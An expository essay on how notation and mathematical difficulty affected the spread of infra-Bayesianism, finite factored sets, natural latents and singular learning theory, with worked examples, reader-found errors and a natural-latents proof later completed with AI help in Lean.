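These are the basic objects from which Appel and Kosoy, and later Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, build an agent's beliefs:

```
2020:  an sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in M±(X) ⊕ ℝ with b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0
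Gelb:  a contribution is a function θ : X → [0, 1] with Σ θ(x) ≤ 1
```

In the 2020 version, X is a compact metric space, a possibly infinite set of outcomes with well-behaved distances and limits. M±(X) contains the signed measures on X, which can give outcomes negative weights, and ⊕ ℝ attaches an ordinary number, b. The total of the negative weights is m⁻(1), and b has to be large enough to cancel it so that no act worth between 0 and 1 in every outcome has a negative expectation. If b is 0.3, weights of 0.5 for rain and −0.1 for dry weather are allowed, but weights of 0.5 and −0.4 are not, because an act worth 0 in the rain and 1 in dry weather would have an expectation of −0.1.

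In Gelb's version, X is a finite set, and each outcome has a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to at most 1.

| | Appel and Kosoy | Gelb |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | An infradistribution: a set of sa-measures that meets seven conditions | A supracontribution: a set of contributions that meets four conditions |
| Its worst case | The lowest m(f) + b, where f is utility | The highest Σ θ(x)L(x), where L is loss |
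| Background needed | Linear algebra and topology, with functional analysis explained on the way | Sums, and what it means for a set to be closed and convex |

Replacing utility with loss only changes the symbols, since a loss of 0.3 is a utility of 0.7. The reader needs fewer prerequisites mostly because X is restricted to a finite set, which Shimi had already done in 2021 with the objects from 2020. If there are n outcomes, an sa-measure is a list of n + 1 numbers, and the reader doesn't need functional analysis. Gelb gives the definition for infinite sets in a footnote, where a contribution has to be a measure again.

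The change in primitives matters more. Gelb's definition has no separate number b. If a contribution adds up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 causes no loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome. In the old notation, this means b must equal 1 minus the total weight. The pair (0.5, 0.5) from the umbrella example meets this requirement, but (1.5, 0) does not, and no supracontribution can express the updated belief. Gelb's definition is therefore simpler partly because it can express less. A reader commented on the fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, that the series does not discuss updating.

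For some problems, though, missing weight is clearly the better primitive. Gelb considers a house with a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and predicts perfectly whether the owner would pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. If $1 million counts as a loss of 1, an owner who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, compared with 0.01 for an owner who would refuse.

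The theory gets this result by letting Murphy choose the blackmailer's prediction. Suppose Murphy chooses "refuse" but the owner pays. The letter then arrives only if there are termites, and the payment contradicts the prediction, so 0.01 of weight disappears. The remaining 0.99 carries no loss. Murphy wants to maximize the loss, so he chooses the correct prediction.

In 2020 Appel and Kosoy got the same effect with what they called the Nirvana trick. An agent that contradicted a prediction received an infinite reward, which Murphy would avoid giving. In a later comment on the post, Appel wrote that the trick had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now followed directly from more elegant mathematics. A contradiction is also easier to understand as a branch with no weight than as one with an infinite reward.

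### Why the first version was so general

Appel and Kosoy required the theory to have a sensible way to update, to treat two beliefs as the same if they always led to the same worst-case values, and to handle environments that respond to the agent's policy, as the blackmailer does.

The negative weights come from the second requirement. To give each belief a single standard form, the authors add to its set every pair that can never change a worst-case value, and they need negative weights to describe all these additions. When a reader asked why they did not use only positive weights, Appel replied that they would then lose a clean description of what to add and a useful correspondence between sets and functions. The introduction compares negative weights to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

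Infinite sets of outcomes are also hard to avoid, because the theory is about agents that may act forever. These are good reasons to state the foundations generally, but a newcomer can follow the umbrella example without that generality. Kosoy has since written that it is unclear how general the beliefs need to be, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule.

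### Readers who got lost

The first technical post began with a notation reference of 30 entries and suggested keeping it open in a second browser tab. There, λ stood for the size of a measure in most of the post but was used to define functions at the end, and g had one meaning in the part on updating and another elsewhere. The post warned that the proofs were hard. The introduction said readers would have to load "a tower of novel concepts" into their heads, which they could not do in one sitting. The authors organised a group reading on the chat service Discord, where they could answer questions.

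Shimi struggled even with both authors' help. He wrote that he did not know enough measure theory and functional analysis to read the posts without "going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages". He thought the authors were very good at giving intuitions, and blamed his difficulty on the theory's complexity and its unexplained links to earlier research.

Other people reported similar trouble in the comments on *Job Offering*, an advertisement for somebody to explain the theory. One person went back to the sequence and found they had "read" the first four posts before giving up. Another recalled that a podcast episode was probably the first treatment they hadn't given up on. A mathematician who had also given up was no longer sure the theory was worth the time. These comments can't show what share of readers gave up, because anyone who found the posts easy had little reason to comment.

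### Distillations

Alignment researchers call this kind of rewriting a distillation. It aims to make existing research easier to understand, not to produce new results. Shimi's, an early one, offered a map of the theory that a reader could study in detail in two hours to an afternoon. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* followed in May 2022, and a non-technical explanation in April 2023. In March 2023 someone offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory.

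Some of these attempts had the same problem. A distillation described as using only high-school mathematics left one reader more confused than before. The reader complained that it left out what kind of object each symbol stood for and how g related to the others. Its author agreed, and said that doing this rigorously would have required a lot of measure theory.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote the job advertisement, which was circulating by March 2022. He called the theory very promising because it could limit how much an agent loses through bad decisions, whereas standard Bayesian theory and an earlier approach called logical induction mainly limit errors in prediction. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) shared the advertisement with a forum for category theorists. Rogers explained that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people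 could follow, and that this project needed a textbook and exercises. Appel was also planning a "living textbook" to explain everything from the beginning.

Gelb's series came closest to meeting the advertisement's requirements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, commissioned the first part. The series explains the motivation and the basics of reinforcement learning before introducing credal sets, and leaves the more general beliefs until the fifth part. Appel and Kosoy's introduction now opens with a note that it uses "obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy". The note directs newcomers to Gelb instead, although the old posts still contain some results not available elsewhere.

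*Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* matches several of Gelb's propositions to the originals and fills in steps that the 2020 proofs left out, which makes the proofs longer. They still rely on standard theorems from topology and measure theory, so checking them takes much the same training as before.

One reader called Gelb's first part the best explanation of its subject they had seen. That is encouraging, but the first part contains little mathematics. A better test would be to ask new readers of each version to work out the coin example.

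### Errors and outside review

Readers of the 2020 posts found misprints, a missing bracket and a confusing sign. Textbooks usually write a signed measure as one positive measure minus another, but the posts wrote it as a positive measure plus a negative one. Appel agreed that the usual convention would be better, but said the proof pages were very slow to edit. The authors also withdrew their first definition, a distance between measures, because another notion of closeness suited the theory better.

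Gelb's series also contains small errors. A reader noticed that the third part described the set of policies as a subset of a larger space when it should have described it as a quotient, in which policies that behave identically count as one. The proof section uses d for the distance between two histories and t for the time at which they first differ, but the first proof several times has d where t is correct. The fifth part states that a payout of $1,001,000 never occurs, then lists that payout where the calculation needs $1 million. A careful reader can correct all of these, and none threatens the theory. Mistakes deep in the proofs would be harder to find, and fewer people have the training to look for them.

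Colleagues commented on drafts of the 2020 forum posts, but no referees reviewed them. Specialists in imprecise probability, the older field that studies sets of distributions, might have spotted some related work sooner. Shimi reports that Kosoy and Appel learned of two important books in the field only after finishing most of their research. Kosoy later acknowledged that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and now considers the link with reinforcement learning to be the main novelty.

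New names may also have obscured connections to earlier work. A reader of Gelb's fifth part pointed out that contributions correspond one-to-one to the weighted probability measures that Joseph Halpern had studied. The reply was that Halpern and his co-author Samantha Leung use a different decision rule. They minimise regret, the gap between what an agent gets and what it could have got, and this works less well when the agent has to learn. The rules do differ, but a shared name for the underlying object would have made them easier to compare.

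### Who uses the theory

Nearly fifty later posts and comments link to the 2020 introduction, among them career advice, prize announcements, a hiring notice and *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* from February 2023. Links like these show that people in the alignment community know about the theory, but not that they use it in their own work. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, a short entry last revised in May 2023, is a sign of interest elsewhere, but it mostly describes the theory.

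Credal sets have a wider audience than infra-Bayesianism. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024), published at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS, uses them to study what happens when the data a system meets differ from its training data. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) studies repeated updates and lists three classical update rules, published between 1967 and 1991. Such papers draw on the older field, so they are not evidence that infra-Bayesianism has spread, but they suggest that machine-learning researchers will read about sets of distributions in a form they recognise.

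Kosoy and Appel's later work has moved closer to that form. It includes research on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. For one class of these problems, Kosoy found an algorithm whose total regret after n rounds grows roughly in proportion to √n, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A paper on decision-estimation theory followed in April 2025. Both subjects are established in learning theory, and specialists can compare the results with others in the field without first accepting Kosoy's views on alignment.

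### Notation, mathematics or relevance

The 2020 notation was an obstacle, but the mathematics was probably a bigger one. Another person who rewrote the theory called the notation frequently unclear and listed it first among three obstacles, before the philosophy and the density of the mathematics. But Shimi blamed the complexity of the theory, and the proofs are still hard in Gelb's version. The definitions became much easier when Gelb restricted the set of outcomes and left out updating, so we can't tell from the rewrite how much new symbols alone would have helped.

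Publishing on a forum put the theory in front of alignment researchers quickly and let readers correct mistakes in public. But the authors could also publish before anyone had made them shorten the notation reference or look harder for earlier work. Shimi would have found the functional analysis no easier in a journal.

Doubts about relevance may explain why so few people persisted. A reader of the May 2022 distillation asked whether the theory had advantages outside decision theory, and why a Bayesian agent with a better decision rule would not do just as well. The main advantage given in reply was realizability. This is a serious answer, but it will persuade only people who already expect theorems about idealised agents to help with real agents.

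Tensor calculus was also hard for many physicists, but they learned it when general relativity gave them a reason to. Most alignment researchers have so far had less reason to learn infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian learning algorithm that worked better than existing ones on a practical problem would probably attract more users to the theory than another introduction would.

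## Finite factored sets, natural latents and singular learning theory

The people who rewrote infra-Bayesianism changed its notation and its mathematics together. Three other theories in AI alignment differ in how much of their notation was new. Scott Garrabrant built finite factored sets from new primitives. John Wentworth and David Lorell wrote their theory of natural latents in diagrams that statisticians already used. The researchers who brought singular learning theory into alignment adopted an existing body of mathematics from the statistician Sumio Watanabe. If familiar notation helps a theory to spread, singular learning theory should have spread the furthest and finite factored sets the least.

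### Two bits and their exclusive-or

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tries to infer the order of events from statistics. Judea Pearl's theory of causation can often do this with causal graphs, in which arrows connect variables, but somebody first has to choose the variables, and a poor choice may lead to faulty reasoning. Garrabrant instead starts with a set of possible outcomes and considers every variable that can be defined on it.

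Suppose a machine produces two bits, so the possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A variable sorts the outcomes into groups, and mathematicians call such a sorting a partition. Three of the partitions are the first bit, the second bit and their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match:

```
first bit     00 01 | 10 11
second bit    00 10 | 01 11
XOR           00 11 | 01 10
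```

A factorization is a set of partitions, called factors, such that picking one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome. The two bits form a factorization. For instance, if the first is 1 and the second is 0, only 10 remains. The first bit and XOR also form one, as do the second bit and XOR. The only other factorization of four outcomes has a single factor, which puts each outcome in its own group.

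The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, so it depends on the factorization:

| Variable | History if the factors are the two bits | History if the factors are the first bit and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | First bit | First bit |
| Second bit | Second bit | First bit and XOR |
| XOR | First bit and second bit | XOR |

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If the factors are the two bits, they are orthogonal and both come before their XOR. If the factors are the first bit and the XOR, the second bit comes last.

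Data can help choose between these, because orthogonal variables must be statistically independent. Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and the second, independently, with probability 0.8. XOR is then 1 with probability 0.2 when the first bit is 1, and 0.8 when it is 0. The first bit and XOR are therefore dependent, so they cannot both be factors. The same is true of the second bit and XOR. The single-factor version still fits, since it doesn't require any independence, but it makes the independence of the two bits a coincidence. If both bits were fair, any two of the three variables would be independent, and the data would not favour any pair over the others.

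### Garrabrant's reasons for new primitives

Somebody who already had these three variables could reach the same conclusion, that the bits came first, by drawing a causal graph. But four outcomes have 15 partitions, each of which is a variable, and many of these determine others. Garrabrant argues that Pearl's methods cannot infer an order among such variables from observation alone. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) gives another motive. Garrabrant hoped to describe loops, such as two chess players each choosing a move by guessing what the other will do, without making "belief" or "agency" a primitive.

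Other choices were only about presentation. Mathematicians more often write X ≤ Y when X is the finer partition, but Garrabrant writes X ≥ Y, because a finer partition distinguishes more outcomes. He also defines a partition in an unusual way, to show its likeness to a factorization, which expresses a set as a product where a partition expresses it as a sum. He gives Frege's sign ⊢ a new meaning too, writing C ⊢ X when the factors in C are enough to determine X. Each choice has a reason, but even a mathematician who knows partitions well has something to relearn.

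### Who took up factored sets

Several people have since worked with the theory. LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page collects posts on the subject, including a set of toy examples by Thomas Kehrenberg, a reformulation by Matthias Mayer and an introduction in pictures by Magdalena Wache. Wache's post has 183 votes and Garrabrant's own introduction has 151, which suggests that readers wanted the pictures, though votes are a poor measure of use. GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* also lists an extension to some infinite sets by Alexander Appel, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, and two posts from 2024 in which J Bostock relates factored sets to Bayesian networks, the diagrams on which Pearl's work is based.

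Wache and Mayer later wrote *Factored space models* (2024) with Garrabrant and others, including a researcher at the University of Amsterdam. The paper presents the theory as an alternative to causal graphs. According to the paper, graphs work well when the relevant variables are known and belong to the same level of abstraction. Factored space models can also handle variables at different levels, such as the temperature of a gas and the motion of the molecules that determine it. The paper uses the term "structural independence" for a relation that plays much the same role as conditional orthogonality did in 2021. A statistician could probably guess the meaning of the newer term more easily, although the underlying objects are still new.

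Using finite factored sets in practice is a harder problem. A set of 8 outcomes has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. Nobody could search all the factorizations of a system as large as a neural network, so people who work on current AI models have little immediate reason to learn the theory, whatever its notation.

### Concepts that two agents share

Natural latents are an attempt to say when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, for example an AI system's into a person's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity the agent does not observe directly, but their explanations may be quite different. The problem is to find when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers.

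Alice's latent has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Two well-separated regions of the gas are independent once the temperature is known, and measuring either region reveals the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions "natural". They coin "redund" for one that meets the redundancy condition.

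Bob's latent only has to meet the mediation condition. It must then determine whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, which by redundancy includes Alice's latent. The conditions are also necessary. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observation determines her latent.

### A diagram step with its error

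In a Bayesian network, arrows show which variables each variable depends on directly. Statisticians usually draw one to define a probability distribution, but Wentworth and Lorell start with a distribution and use the network to make a claim about it. The diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂, for example, expresses the mediation condition for a latent Λ. If the claim is only approximately true, they give its error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the one the diagram describes.

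They also let a variable appear twice, as in M ← X → M, which means that X determines M. The diagram's error is the uncertainty about M that remains when X is known, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. All biases are equally likely beforehand. M is the median of the first batch, which is simply the side that came up more often. The first batch determines M exactly. The second batch nearly determines it, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, because the two batches disagree only if the coin is close to fair. One of their rules allows a new copy of M to be attached to any variable that determines it, as long as the errors are added:

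```
X₁ ← bias → X₂                error 0
M ← X₁ ← bias → X₂            error 0
M ← X₁ ← bias → X₂ → M        error 0.058 bits
M ← bias → M                  error at most 0.058 bits
```

The last line means that the bias nearly determines the median. The general theorem gives a looser bound of 0.12 bits, because it uses the larger error for both batches. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the diagrams give a fairly good bound with almost no algebra.

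Wentworth and Lorell's *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023) explains that they write proofs in diagrams because these are easier to read and because a proof of an exact result extends automatically to the approximate case.

### What the diagrams leave to the reader

To combine arrows from two diagrams, a user first has to find an order for the variables in which no arrow in either diagram points backwards, a condition that is not visible in the drawing. Borrowed notation saves readers from learning new signs, but the directions of the arrows can mislead anyone used to causal graphs. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* describes a widget that picks up faults at each step of an assembly line. A diagram that starts at step 3 and runs backwards to step 1 is just as correct as one in the natural order, because both describe the same probabilities.

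One of the rules was originally wrong. It allowed users to rearrange the arrows within any group of fully connected variables. Suppose that A, B and C are copies of the same coin toss, which the diagram C → A → B represents correctly. Reversing the arrow between A and B gives C → A ← B, which falsely implies that C and B are independent. A reader called Oli helped to find the error, and the post now restricts the rule to groups with no arrows coming in from outside.

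A reader has also been translating the rules into string diagrams, a notation from category theory, and has found that one of the rules follows from the general set-up. Another commenter found the explanation "difficult to parse".

### A failed proof and its replacement

A much more serious error came to light in 2025. Wentworth and Lorell had two definitions of a natural latent. In the looser, "stochastic" one, the observations need not determine the latent. In an example from one of their readers, the temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Under the stricter, "deterministic" definition, the latent must be something each observation does reveal, such as whether it is cold enough to cause both. This example works only if the fogging and the goose pimples start at about the same temperature. Wentworth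 and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good.

The authors offered a $500 bounty for a proof, then published one themselves in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof relied on a result from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) recounts how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to work through the argument and improve its numbers, and found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours.

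The proof scaled down pairs of probabilities and then used an approximation that is valid only if the two are nearly equal. Dividing 0.2 and 0.1 by a thousand, for example, makes their difference tiny, but one is still twice the other. Harwood and Gillen produced a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, although the theorem had limited it to a factor of nine. With Lorell's help they then found cases in which the error grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples on their own computers but had taken them for rounding errors. Gillen had also suspected rounding errors and spent a day looking for a bug.

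This was good reviewing, but we can learn little about diagrams from it, because the mistake was in ordinary calculus. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem of *Natural Latents*, whose proof does not use the faulty result.

Harwood and Gillen tried to repair the proof but succeeded only in special cases. Harwood posted some intermediate results in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. In January 2026 the two guessed that an automated theorem prover might succeed within a year or two. Seven months later, Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, announced a proof that AI models had helped to write in Lean. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Other people soon lowered the figure to 698 and then to 96, and numerical searches suggest that the best possible value is close to 2.

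The size of this constant matters. If the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows the deterministic one an error of nearly 18 bits, which is too large for most purposes. A factor of 96 allows just under 1 bit, and a factor of 2 allows only 0.02 bits.

Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, calling it unfit "for even impolite human company", and had not studied carefully how it worked. But one commenter had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, without AI, and showed that the proof also established that version. This is strong evidence that the formal statement is the intended one. Another contributor extended the result to any number of observations, then noticed that the formal proof covered a weaker kind of redundancy than intended. The contributor has since fixed this misformalisation.

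A separate difficulty is that natural latents are not robust to very small changes in a distribution, as a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows. The paper recovers a bound for one particular construction, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's singular learning theory is older than the other two theories and began outside alignment research. A statistical model is singular if, at some settings of its parameters, certain small changes barely affect its predictions. Neural networks are singular, so much of classical statistics does not apply to them. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives this as the reason for using Watanabe's theory, which already covered such models. Alignment researchers hope to use it to detect changes inside a network during training.

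The theory's central formula is about free energy, which measures how badly a model predicts a set of data when averaged over all its parameter settings. For data Y₁ to Yₙ, parameters w and a prior φ(w), which weights the settings before any data arrive,

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(Y₁|w) × … × p(Yₙ|w) φ(w) dw.

For large n, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives it as

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (θ − 1) log log n + a bounded random term.

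Here Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss per data point at the true parameter, λ is the learning coefficient and θ is its multiplicity, a correction that is often 1. In practice, a lower λ means a simpler model. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, so the formula penalises each parameter equally. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller.

The coefficient describes how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the standard rises. Suppose the right prediction is always 0. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has an excess loss of roughly w₁² + w₂², while the model w₁w₂x has one of roughly (w₁w₂)². If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the proportions of settings with a sufficiently low excess loss are:

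| Excess loss below | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | w₁w₂x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.79% |

Making the standard a hundred times stricter shrinks the first proportion a hundredfold, so λ is 1. The second shrinks only about sevenfold. Its λ is 1/2, which alone would give a tenfold reduction (the square root of a hundred), and its multiplicity of 2 accounts for the difference. Both models have two parameters, but the second has many more good settings because either parameter can be zero.

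Researchers can also calculate a local learning coefficient around one setting, such as the one a network has reached in training. Suppose a simple solution has a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a coefficient of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per data point. With 1,000 data points, the complex solution's total loss is lower by 10, but its complexity term is higher by 40 × log 1,000, or about 276, so the simple solution has the lower free energy. With 100,000 data points, its total loss is lower by 1,000 and its complexity term is higher by about 461, so the complex solution has the lower free energy. A Bayesian learner would therefore switch from the simple solution to the complex one as data accumulated. Neural networks are not trained by Bayesian averaging, so researchers need experiments to find out how well the formula describes them.

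### One quantity with two names

Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. Its plainer name, "learning coefficient", was already used in statistics before alignment researchers adopted it. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, uses both names and credits the underlying result to Watanabe's work of 2009. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) also describes "learning coefficient" as the name used in statistical learning.

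The two names are not always interchangeable. *The Local Learning Coefficient* treats the coefficient and the threshold as equal, but *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* defines the local coefficient as half the threshold. Both are correct, because the first applies the threshold to the excess loss and the second applies it to functions that are squared to get the loss. In the example with w₁w₂x, the threshold of w₁w₂ is 1 and that of (w₁w₂)² is 1/2. A reader who copied a threshold from one paper into a formula from the other could be wrong by a factor of two.

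The estimator was probably more useful to newcomers than the name, because software that estimates the coefficient lets researchers study larger networks without first learning algebraic geometry. The coefficient's exact value is known for only a few kinds of model, including deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of ordinary neural networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that general formulas are still largely unknown even for three-layer networks, and derives upper limits instead. The paper credits *The Local Learning Coefficient* with developing an estimator for the coefficient and showing that it can detect differences in complexity caused by practical choices in training.

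The exact results also help with review, because anyone can test an estimator on a network whose coefficient is known. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) calculates coefficients for deep linear networks and cites an empirical method for estimating them. The other two theories have no close equivalent. Researchers can use Lean to check a proof about natural latents, but not to establish that a trained network contains one.

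The word "local" and the estimator became known through the same 2023 paper, so we can't separate their effects by looking at what happened afterwards. Statisticians did adopt the term, which appears in the title of the paper on three-layer networks. But most machine-learning researchers could have done little with the name without a way to calculate the quantity.

### Whether borrowed notation spread further

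The prediction is partly right. Singular learning theory has users outside alignment forums, in statistics and algebraic geometry, but most of them came to it before alignment researchers did. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe, for example, published exact coefficients for one kind of model as early as 2005. A fairer count would include only work that uses something the newer researchers added, such as the local coefficient or its estimator. Two papers from 2026 use the local coefficient, but they are too few to show a trend.

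Natural latents use borrowed diagrams, but have not clearly spread further than finite factored sets. Each theory has attracted a handful of outside contributors, mostly through the same forum. Contributors to factored sets have extended the theory and explained it in new ways, and two became co-authors. Contributors to natural latents have mainly worked on one conjecture, which came with a cash prize and later with Lean code that anyone with access to a good AI model could try to improve, so the diagrams may have played little part in attracting them.

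The sources of funding also differed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported Garrabrant's 2021 paper. The Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for *Natural Latents*, and the British research agency ARIA funded Harwood's part in the work with Gillen on the conjecture. Funding gives people time to learn a difficult notation and can also be used to pay outsiders to look for mistakes.

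The most serious confounder may be that researchers can apply singular learning theory to a trained network by estimating its learning coefficient, whereas the worked examples for factored sets and natural latents are bits, coins and gases. This would give a machine-learning researcher a reason to prefer singular learning theory even if Watanabe had written it in entirely new symbols.

Three cases cannot settle the question, especially when the theory with the most familiar mathematics is also the oldest and the easiest to apply to current models. An experiment could remove some of these differences by teaching half of a group of statisticians about the two bits with histories and factors, and the other half with a Bayesian network, then asking everyone the same questions about which variable came first.
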